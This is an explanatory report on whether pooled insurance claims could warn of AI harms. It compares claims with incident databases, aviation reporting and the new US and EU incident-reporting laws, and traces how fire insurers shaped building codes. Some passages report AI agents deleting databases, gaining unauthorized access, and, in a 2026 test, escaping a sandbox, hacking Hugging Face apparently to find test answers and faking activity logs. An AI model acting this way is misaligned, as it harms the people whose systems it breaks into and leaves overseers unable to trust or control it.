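# Insurance claims data as an early warning system for AI harms

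## How a harm becomes an insurance record

Insurance claims data are insurers' records of the losses that people and companies have asked them to pay for. Insurers use these records to settle claims and set prices, and safety researchers have sometimes used them to identify hazards. If many insurers pooled their records in one format, the data might reveal new kinds of AI failure sooner than voluntary incident reports do, such as those in public AI incident databases.

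A claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss under a policy. An incident here is any event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whether or not anyone filed a claim. Turning an incident into a claims record takes several steps, and information is lost in most of them.

### The life of a claim

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to pay its clients' bills. On March 2 the firm updates its list of suppliers, and the agent begins to confuse suppliers with similar names. Over the next five weeks it sends 60 payments, totaling $300,000 of one client's money, to the wrong companies.

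No insurer knows about the problem yet. The only record is the agent's log, if the firm keeps one, and it may be the best evidence of the cause that anyone will ever have. In late March a clerk happens to spot a wrong payment and stops it. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and no insurer will hear of it because nobody lost money. The client discovers the problem on April 20, when an unpaid laundry company calls.

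The firm gets $90,000 back from the companies that received the money. The client wants the other $210,000, and on June 15, fifteen weeks after the first wrong payment, the firm notifies its insurer. The time between a harm and its appearance in a usable record is called the reporting lag. Fifteen weeks is a plausible guess. Friedland's *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for actuaries (the people who estimate insurers' future costs), includes an example in which a car insurer first hears about a November accident in February.

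Before notifying anyone, the firm has to work out which policy to claim under. First-party insurance pays policyholders for their own losses, such as a burned warehouse. Liability insurance pays for harm that policyholders have done to others. Here a client's money is missing, so the firm turns to its professional liability policy. If the agent had misdirected the firm's own money, the firm might have tried its cyber policy, but with little chance of success. FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026* points out that a mistaken payment by a company's own agent involves no intruder and no unauthorized access, so a policy that pays for breaches may not apply. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists technology errors-and-omissions, professional liability and crime insurance as other policies that might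 cover an agent's mistakes. Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, said that where AI claims fit "is still kind of being figured out". A pool that took in only cyber claims would miss the bookkeeping firm's loss.

Policy wording also determines whether a record exists. If a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, insurers call this silent coverage, and a claim under it may not show that AI played any part in the loss. If a policy excludes a kind of loss, the policyholder has little reason to claim for it, and the lack of claims could be mistaken for a good safety record. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), cyber insurers in August 2026 were mostly clarifying how existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, though some executives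 said that parts of the industry were discussing targeted ones.

The insurer now assigns an adjuster, who investigates the claim and opens a file. Friedland lists what adjusters generally review: the dates of the policy and of the event, the exclusions, the limits and deductibles, the extent of the damage, who was at fault and who else might pay. Nearly all of this helps determine how much the insurer owes, but an engineer might learn something from the inquiry into fault. The firm will probably blame the agent's developer, and the developer may answer that the firm configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes this kind of dispute as likely. The adjuster may well ask for the logs, so Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve those that show an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions,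 along with any human approvals. But because the dispute is about money, the two sides can settle before anyone has established what went wrong.

The adjuster also sets a reserve, an estimate of what the insurer will still have to pay on the claim. The firm's policy has a $50,000 retention, the part of a loss the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, so the adjuster enters $160,000. Another insurer could enter a quite different figure on the same facts. Friedland imagines a malpractice claim under a policy with a $1 million limit, where lawyers see an 80% chance that the insurer pays nothing and a 20% chance that it pays the full limit. Some insurers would reserve $0 (the likeliest outcome), some $200,000 (the expected value) and some $1 million (the most they could owe). Averaging the reserves on open claims from these insurers would therefore mix three different measures.

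Then someone chooses a cause-of-loss code, the label an insurer gives a claim to say what produced the loss, and most of the detail is lost. Sandink, D'Souza and Ledra (2014), in *Improving Industry Loss Data*, examined the codes in two Canadian databases that together held about 12 million property and liability claims. Insurers had been using the same codes for some twenty years. Water damage to homes had three: buildings, contents and "special". A sewer backup, seepage through a basement wall and rain driven in through a storm-damaged roof were all likely to be coded as "special", although they have different causes and remedies. Sandink and colleagues proposed finer codes, but had to limit the detail because claims staff have little time for coding. IMA's *Unlocking Insights*, an insurance broker's note, warns that less experienced administrators sometimes do the initial coding. Even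 hail claims can be recorded wrongly. Verisk's *The Cost of Misclassified Claims*, a paper by a company that sells weather data to insurers, charts the share of hail claims with no hail within a day of the recorded date.

The insurer will probably code the bookkeeping firm's claim as something like "professional error", and the adjuster's notes may mention software. Neither is likely to record that the agent matched suppliers by name and ignored their account numbers, which is the detail that would help another user of the same agent.

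In February the client accepts $190,000, of which the firm pays its $50,000 and the insurer pays $140,000. In March, a year after the first wrong payment, the adjuster closes the file. The claim is now a closed claim, meaning that the insurer has paid, settled or dropped it, and the file is as complete as it will get. The database lists a professional error costing $140,000, although the failure misdirected $300,000. Some claims take far longer. In Friedland's car example, the insurer closes the file in March 2010, reopens it in January 2011 and closes it again in March 2012, more than three years after the accident. By then the cost has risen from an initial estimate of $15,000 to $49,000.

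### Losses that have happened but are not yet on file

The date on a claim can also mislead readers about when the harm happened. An occurrence policy (also called losses-occurring) covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the claim arrives years later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy period. Axco's *What is a Claims-Made?* gives the example of a professional firm that receives a negligence claim in that period and reports it in time. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines claims-made policies more strictly, requiring the event to fall within the policy term as well.

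Suppose the client had waited a year before demanding its money, and the firm's policy covered earlier errors. The claim would fall under the following year's policy. An analyst who sorted claims by policy year would date the failure a year late, and might blame a newer version of the agent. To avoid this mistake, a pool has to request both the date of the event and the date of the report. Insurers generally keep both, according to a textbook chapter from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001).

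Some harms have already happened without any insurer hearing about them. Actuaries call these losses "incurred but not reported". They also use the phrase more broadly to include later growth in the cost of known claims, reopened claims, and claims received but not yet recorded. The sums are large; in US industry data from 2008 that Friedland cites, adjusters' estimates on known claims came to less than half of what insurers still expected to pay.

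This lag can make a worsening problem look like an improving one. An analyst who counts claims in early December might find 12 from errors in the spring and only 4 from errors in the autumn. If claims take about fifteen weeks to arrive, most of the autumn claims will not have arrived yet. Actuaries correct for this by studying how claims from earlier years developed. That works well for car accidents, but a new failure mode (a distinct, repeatable way in which a system goes wrong) has no earlier claims to study. Delays also vary by line of insurance. Friedland notes that insurers usually know the final cost of damage to cars within a year or two, whereas general liability claims can take many years and sometimes decades.

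### Why a count needs a denominator

Exposure is the amount of insured activity that could produce claims. For cars the usual unit is the insured vehicle year, one vehicle insured for one year. Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, which the Casualty Actuarial Society writes as F = kC/E, where C is the number of claims, E the exposure and k a scale factor such as 1,000. Take two invented payment agents, each with a year of claims:

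| | Claims | Insured agents | Claims per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Agent B | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

A has four times as many claims as B, but B's claim frequency is five times as high. If B were no worse than A, its 1,000 users would produce about two claims a year, and the chance of seeing ten or more would be roughly one in 20,000, provided the claims were independent. B's ten claims are therefore a signal, meaning a pattern that is unlikely under normal conditions and so calls for investigation. Claims involving AI may not be independent, however. Morgan Lewis notes that one shared platform could contribute to claims at many organizations at once, so B's ten claims might all come from a single fault. That fault would still be useful to know about for someone looking for new failures.

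If B has 6,000 users and 30 claims next year, its claims will have tripled, but its claim frequency will have halved, from 10 per 1,000 users to 5.

Choosing the unit of exposure is harder for software than for cars. If each copy of B made ten times as many payments as each copy of A, B was twice as safe per payment in the first year. Insurers would have to agree on a unit and report it correctly. Verisk's *High Quality Analytics from High Quality Data* lists misreported exposure among the four errors its reviewers find most often in insurers' data, even in established lines of business.

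Severity is the average cost of a claim. In *Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin (2016) divide $18.75 million of reported losses by 7,500 claims to get $2,500. They add that the analyst must decide whether to count claims that closed without payment. That decision matters because, if an insurer had denied the bookkeeping firm's claim under an AI exclusion, the claim would have cost the insurer almost nothing but contained the same evidence about the agent.

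### Four tests for any source of warnings

The same four questions apply to claims on buildings, cars, drugs or AI agents, and to voluntary reports as well.

- How soon does the record appear? The bookkeeping firm's insurer had a notice after fifteen weeks and a closed file after a year, before any time that a pool would need to collect and combine the data.
- What share of harms does it contain? Near misses are missing, and so are most losses that fall under an exclusion or below the retention. Retentions can be very high: Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) describes a policy under which a company must incur $1 million in covered loss before it gets up to $100,000 for a fraudulent transfer.
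- Can anyone calculate a rate from it? That takes exposure in a consistent unit, including the users who had no trouble.
- Can a reader learn from it why the failure happened? A code seldom suffices. Adjusters' notes and logs might.

The first and last of these conflict, since a claim is least informative on the day it arrives. Voluntary reports can do well on the last and fail on the third. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. The founder described the incident publicly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives part of the cause, an access token with too many permissions. An engineer can learn from that account what to fix, but not how many companies run similar agents without losing anything. If insurers can add something to public reports,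 it is probably that number.

### Pricing a known hazard and discovering a new one

Insurers already pool claims data, mainly to set prices. Almost no insurer has enough losses of its own to price everything it sells, according to NAIC's *Statistical Handbook of Data Available to Insurance Regulators* (2012). State regulators therefore designate organizations called statistical agents. These agents tell insurers how to code their premiums and losses, then combine the data and send the totals to the states. Who else may see the data depends on each state's laws on public records, trade secrets and privacy.

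An insurer can price cover for wrong payments knowing little more than how often claims occur and how much they cost. If 2 policies in every 1,000 produce a claim each year, at an average of $140,000, the expected cost is $280 a policy, whether the AI agents confuse names, misplace decimal points or pay the same invoice twice. Discovering a new problem means noticing that several of those claims share a failure mode that nobody had seen the year before, which the average does not show.

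Data standards that suit pricing can be too loose for discovering new harms. Under the NAIC rules, an insurer must correct its records until those with missing or invalid codes account for less than 5% of the dollars in a line of insurance in a state, or less than $10,000 if that is more. Pricing can tolerate that much error, but the faulty records could include every claim from a new failure mode. Valid codes can also be useless for discovery. According to the handbook, an insurer could file a varied book of business under one valid code and quite likely pass every check for completeness and validity.

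For this reason, the statistical organizations also look for odd patterns that could be coding mistakes, such as claim frequencies outside the expected range, and ask the insurer about them. According to the handbook, some of the unusual data will turn out to be correct. Once the insurer has confirmed the figures, no further checking is needed for pricing, but someone looking for a new hazard would start with those confirmed oddities.

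## What AI incident reports catch and miss

Claims data are worth pooling only if they add something to existing records of AI failures. Most of those records are voluntary incident reports that anyone can read online. A few recent laws also require AI developers to report the most serious incidents to a government.

### Databases built from news stories

The best-known collection of AI incident reports is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in 2020. Members of the public submit alleged incidents to it and similar databases, and editors filter the submissions and publish the results online (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). A submission is usually a link to a news article. The editors decide whether the article describes a new incident or one already on file, so a single entry can have dozens of articles. They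 accept near misses as well as harms, but near misses seldom make the news.

The OECD launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. Its software crawls the web for media reports and classifies them, so nobody has to submit anything. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the articles on each incident in the AI Incident Database and sort it by type of risk, apparent cause and severity of harm. This makes incidents easier to compare, but the model cannot supply a cause that no journalist found.

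All three therefore depend heavily on what the press covers. The deletion of PocketOS's databases became public because the founder chose to describe it. The bookkeeping firm whose agent misdirected 60 payments has no reason to do the same, and a journalist who heard about the payments might not think them worth a story, but the firm's insurer has a file on them.

Journalists like novelty, so they cover the first lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases but not the five-hundredth. A database built from news may therefore record a strange new failure fairly quickly but be a poor guide to how common it has become. It will probably do worst with failures that are new but dull, such as an agent that confuses suppliers with similar names. Insurance claims can add the most information about these failures.

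Wei and Heim conclude that the databases also often lack the information an engineer would need to learn from a failure, partly because the companies involved do not take part. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, American dam engineers, professional organizations and several federal programs supply material to a shared directory of dam incidents.

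### Why the yearly counts disagree

According to the insurer Allianz, the MIT tracker recorded 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, gives 362 for 2025. The tracker's figure is a quarter higher, although both counts start from the AI Incident Database.

Timing could explain much of the gap. Editors keep adding old incidents as they learn of them, so a count of 2025 incidents made in January 2026 will be lower than one made that June. The same reporting lag makes an insurer's latest year look too good. The two teams may also date incidents differently, one by when the event happened and the other by when it was submitted. Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. If a chatbot gives 50 people the same dangerous advice, an editor could enter that as one incident or as 50. The OECD's software groups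 articles by its own method, so its totals are not comparable with either team's figure.

None of these counts is a rate, because the databases do not record how much people used AI. The MIT count rose by 48% from 2024 to 2025. If AI use doubled over that period, incidents per use fell by about a quarter, but if it grew by only 20%, incidents per use rose by about a quarter. Both calculations assume that the database contained the same share of incidents in each year. That share may have changed, because it depends on how many journalists were interested in AI and how much time the editors had.

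### How pilots report their own mistakes

Voluntary reporting can work much better than this. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the "gold standard" among voluntary systems run by an organization other than the regulator.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a national reporting system and had NASA run it. Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in the system to the fact that NASA does not regulate airlines.

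Suppose a controller tells a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet, and the distracted pilot climbs to 11,000 before noticing. No other aircraft is near. The pilot fills in a NASA form with an account of what happened and, on a separate strip, a name and phone number. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and one may call the pilot to ask why it happened. If the hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the pilot. Controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers can file reports too.

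NASA then stamps the strip, mails it back and keeps no record of the name. Analysts delete the names of people and companies from the account, and generalize or remove dates, times and other details that could reveal who wrote it. The rest goes into a public database.

FAA rules bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence for a penalty. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, a pilot who filed within ten days can show the returned strip and usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, as long as the mistake was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

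The system collects so many near misses partly because it excludes accidents. It protects people who broke a rule without causing a crash, and gives them ten days to report an event that perhaps nobody else noticed. An insurer would never hear about the pilot's extra 1,000 feet. The person who made the error also explains its cause in their own words. But the reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because reporting is voluntary and NASA warns that its totals are only a lower limit on how often something happens.

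### Why AI has no equivalent

AI developers and users have no comparable place to send a report. Bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system at NIST, the federal standards agency, but copying the form and the database would be easier than the rest of the work.

Who receives the reports matters most. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few of the systems were used both to learn from failures and to punish them, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They add that regulators may prefer not to ask for reports that could make them look bad. Illinois has combined the two roles. Its new law, described below, requires developers to send their incident reports to the attorney general, who is also the only official able to sue them for breaking that law.

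A new agency would also have less to offer in return for reports. The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, so its promise not to do so gives pilots a reason to report. Most people who build or use AI agents have no license to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer or a customer's lawsuit, and an agency could protect them from those only if legislators gave it the power.

An incident report also depends on someone noticing the failure. A pilot knows that the aircraft went too high, but the bookkeeping firm took seven weeks to learn that anything was wrong. According to Wei and Heim, some model developers have no channel for users to report the harms they do notice, and existing forms do not always capture what happened.

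Removing names from incident reports would protect an airline pilot better than it would protect a leading AI company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known in January 2026 to meet California's definition of a "frontier developer." Readers of an anonymous report about such a company would have had only two known candidates. Far more businesses use AI agents, so an anonymous reporting system might be easier to build for them than for developers.

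### What the law requires in December 2026

Researchers who study reporting systems have mostly recommended a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. They argue that a broad or vague mandate could discourage participation or overwhelm the system with poor data. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes also letting the public report and having an independent board investigate the worst cases. So far, American states have enacted the narrow mandate and given the public a way to report the same severe events.

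| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
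| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

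- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

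Only the last kind can be a near miss.

In Illinois and New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts, at the latest, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, according to the copy of the statute on CounselStack, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. All three states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois can penalize only large developers, by up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

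The public will see little of these reports because all three states exempt them from public records laws. California's emergency office may share them with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may have trade secrets blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). Each state will instead produce an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the names. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's is due in 2029. New York's reports will go to a department that also supervises insurers, so one agency could in principle compare them with claims.

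Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Under the Act, a "serious incident" includes the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed the rules for these systems. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products as safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty may not be formally postponed. But it will probably have little effect until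 the rules on high-risk systems apply.

The Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force. It applies to providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets the deadline at 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under a recent amendment, the AI Office will also receive some reports about high-risk systems, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as part of a move toward central enforcement. The Act creates no public register of incidents, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets.

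None of these laws would have required a report on the bookkeeping firm's $300,000 loss or the PocketOS database incident. The American thresholds are far too high to cover them, neither company trains frontier models, and a program that pays bills is unlikely to count as high-risk in Europe. Ordinary commercial losses, the kind businesses insure against, therefore still become public only if somebody reports them voluntarily.

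### The break-in that nobody had to report

Even a spectacular incident can fall outside what the law covers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with their safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then published an account on July 16. OpenAI did not link the attack to its test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

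At a hearing in August, a California official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like the law's fourth category, but that category has an exception for tests and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public learned the details because OpenAI released them and gave outside investigators limited access.

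KQED warned in July that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Mission Local reported that by September both Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. That month Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website about four months earlier, in May. By then OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, also concluded that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

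An insurer might have heard about the incident sooner, because a company that has been hacked has a financial reason to notify its cyber insurer promptly, whether or not the intruder's owner ever comes forward. But the first notice might well have described an unknown attacker, and if the insurer never updated the file, the loss would have been recorded as an ordinary hack.

### How much goes unreported

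Researchers in other fields have measured how complete incident reports are. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study in which Dolbeer estimated that the FAA was receiving reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff accounted for 7% of the reports in the database. Voluntary reporting in health care has done worse. CSET found that it missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

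There seems to be no estimate for AI of the share of incidents that go unreported or of the usual delay. The German website is only one case, so it is weak evidence about the average. Pooled claims could help even if they never revealed a new failure, because comparing two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can show how many events are missing from both.

Suppose a pool contains 200 AI losses from one year, a public database contains 100 incidents of the same kinds, and 10 events appear in both. The database contains 5% of the pool's losses. If it also contains 5% of the losses outside the pool, its 100 incidents are 5% of a total of about 2,000. The true total would probably be higher, because large losses are more likely both to produce claims and to get news coverage, which inflates the overlap. This method would not work for harms that seldom lead to claims, such as fake intimate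 images. It also requires matching claims with news stories, and insurers might refuse to release the necessary names and dates.

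## Buildings: fire and storm losses and the codes they shaped

In the late 1870s, the insurers of New England's textile mills began to study their own loss records and found causes of fire that mill owners had overlooked. These insurers were mutuals, owned by the factories they insured. Edward Atkinson became president of one of them, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, in 1878. Atkinson (1900) recalled in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* that the mutuals then had no tables of losses and relied on what two officers could remember.

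### Lanterns, oil and electric light

In 1879 the mutuals started to compile their combined losses each year. Atkinson's company also sorted its own losses since 1850 into ten classes of property. Losses had come to more than 60% of premiums in one class and only 10% in another. From these figures, Atkinson could see where to raise rates and demand better protection. But most classes contained too few properties to establish a rule, and one large fire could distort a class's average for years.

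Information on causes came from a separate record, the notes that the company's secretary, William Whiting, had kept on each fire for nearly thirty years. When Atkinson tabulated the fires by cause, broken lanterns stood out in the number of fires and in the money lost. The company then examined the lanterns in the mills and could not find a safe one. Developing a safe lantern at a moderate price took five years. After that, by Atkinson's account, the company had no considerable loss from a faulty lantern.

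The claims records revealed this hazard, but only after some thirty years, and only because Whiting had written down how each fire started. If he had recorded each loss only as "fire", the records would not have shown the role of lanterns.

A single claim could also be enough to reveal a hazard if someone investigated it. In one weaving room, a fire that began at an overheated bearing jumped from loom to loom, skipping many, and melted the solder on a gas meter at the far end without scorching a towel that hung just below. Atkinson's company suspected that the lubricating oil was giving off vapor. In a test, 24% of the oil evaporated in ten hours at 140 degrees, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. The company asked other mills for samples and found only one safe mineral oil on the market. Atkinson told the other makers that he would warn his members against their oils. They threatened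 to sue, but then changed how they distilled the oils.

Insurers learned of the danger from electric light more quickly, through many small claims that arrived before a large one. In its first year in the insured mills, electric light caused very frequent fires but no very heavy loss, and the company's experts wrote rules for installing it. The Edison Electric Light Co complained in a January 1882 bulletin that fires from arc lights, an early and very bright kind of lamp, had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people". By then, New York's fire insurers had adopted their own wiring rules. If the mills' policies had carried retentions as high as those in some cyber policies today, the insurers might never have heard about the small fires.

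### From the laboratory to the building code

For the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, builders ran miles of electrical wiring beneath and beside walls of plaster and jute, which burn easily. The fair's insurers considered refusing coverage but instead sent for William Merrill, an electrical inspector for Boston's fire insurers. They issued their policies at least partly because of his inspections of the wiring and exhibits, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1894, with backing from fire insurers and some equipment makers, Merrill opened the laboratory that became UL, above a fire patrol station in Chicago.

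UL's first report concerned an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and did not insulate. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. From 1906 it also sent inspectors into factories, and a product that passed both testing and inspection could carry a UL label. About half of the products submitted in those early decades failed. After 1917 UL relied on manufacturers' fees rather than insurers' money, and it charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed.

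Unlike a claims record, a laboratory can find a fault before anyone suffers a loss. But engineers still have to decide what to test and what abuse to test it for, and reports of losses helped them decide. UL's newsletter, which began in 1915, printed short accounts of fires and accidents with electrical causes because its engineers could learn from them.

Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to agree on common standards. The association used UL's test results in its codes. Insurers wrote some of the rules with other groups. The 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* came from a conference that included architects, electrical and mechanical engineers, and street railways.

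The National Board, the fire insurers' national trade association, published the first model building code in the United States in 1905. *Fire Protection History Part 149* (Building Code Resource Library, 2013) records four years of committee work on the code. In a 1952 speech excerpted in *Fire Protection History-Part 118* (Schulte, 2013), the Board's engineer James Evans traced the code to a long series of city fires. Chicago lost 17,430 buildings in 1871, Boston lost 776 in 1872, and Baltimore lost 80 city blocks in 1904. The fire risk in crowded cities was obvious without claims data, but the claims measured the cost and gave insurers a strong motive to act, since the Boston fire had bankrupted several of them.

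### How a town's grade reaches a premium

A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report by the think tank CSIS, most of these governments do, partly because insurers grade each community's enforcement and price their policies accordingly.

The practice began with fire protection. In 1916 the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted its *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States*. The Board's engineers surveyed water supplies, fire departments, alarm systems and the danger that a fire would spread across a city (Building Code Resource Library, *Fire Protection History Part 173*, 2013). The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a data company owned by Verisk, does this work today.

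A hypothetical town has 4,000 insured houses. ISO collects information about the town's fire protection and awards up to 50 points for the fire department, 40 for the water supply and 10 for emergency call handling, with a few extra points for fire prevention. The total puts the town in Class 6 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

ISO gives the class to insurers. It also pools their claims and supplies them with estimates of what future claims will cost. An insurer uses both to work out a rate, adds its expenses and profit, and files the result with the state regulator. (Some insurers use their own methods instead.)

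The town then lays a new water main, adds hydrants and moves up to Class 4. If insurers charge 8% less in that class, each year a household that was paying $1,000 saves $80, and the 4,000 households together save $320,000. The town council can weigh that sum against the cost of the main. Voters notice their premiums even if they don't read the fire code, and companies notice premiums when deciding where to build a warehouse.

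Claims help set the size of the discount, but the grade comes from inspection, so a weak water supply lowers a town's grade before it contributes to any fire losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rating schedule for AI agents, along with standards like UL's.

### Hurricane Andrew

In 1992 ISO was grading towns on how well they could fight fires, but not yet on how well they enforced their building codes. That August, Hurricane Andrew struck the southern edge of the Miami area. It destroyed 25,524 homes and damaged another 101,241, according to USA Today.

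The damage surprised people because south Florida supposedly had some of the country's strongest codes. AIR Worldwide's *Why Building Code Standards and Enforcement Matter* blames inadequate enforcement. Ricardo Alvarez, a former building inspector, told USA Today that contractors had cut corners during the long stretch without a major storm. They had used flimsy particle board instead of plywood under the roofs, and staples instead of roofing nails. The rules also varied. Florida's 1974 minimum code let each local government choose one of four codes, then amend and enforce it as it saw fit, according to FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

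Insurers' claims could not have revealed the staples in advance. A stapled roof works about as well as a nailed one until a very strong wind arrives, so years of calm weather had produced a reassuring claims record. An inspector could have found the staples in 1991 by lifting a few shingles, without waiting for a storm. Insurers had also been estimating future losses from past ones, with some adjustment for recent trends. Claims Journal's *Slideshow* (2012), citing an industry institute, reports that this method had not accounted for growth in population density and construction.

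After the storm, the claims showed where the damage was and how much it cost, but to explain it, people had to examine the wreckage and see how the roofs had failed. The International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* puts the insured losses attributed to poor enforcement in Miami-Dade County at $4 billion. Claims alone cannot produce that figure, because it also requires an estimate of the damage the same wind would have done to well-built houses.

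Insurers responded by relying more on catastrophe models, which simulate many possible storms and estimate the damage each would do to insured buildings. In 1995 ISO began to grade code enforcement. It assigns each community a class based on which codes the community has adopted and how it enforces them, according to Verisk's *Florida's Investment in Building Codes Pays Off*. Insurers can use that class when setting prices, much as they use the fire grade. Florida replaced its patchwork of local codes with a statewide code that took effect in 2002.

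Good evidence from claims came later, after Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004. The Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety (IBHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied the claims and found that modern, enforced codes had reduced the number of residential claims by 60% and their severity by 42% (Ramanathan, 2019). Together, those reductions would cut losses per insured house by about 77%. But houses built to modern codes are also newer, so their age probably explains part of the difference.

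### The Alabama roofs

IBHS also developed FORTIFIED, a voluntary building standard stricter than most codes. To earn the Roof level, a house needs stronger fasteners, reinforced roof edges, and a sealed deck that keeps rain out even if the shingles blow off. The Gold level adds stronger doors and windows and ties the roof, walls and foundation together. A trained evaluator must verify every item, and IBHS checks the evaluator's evidence.

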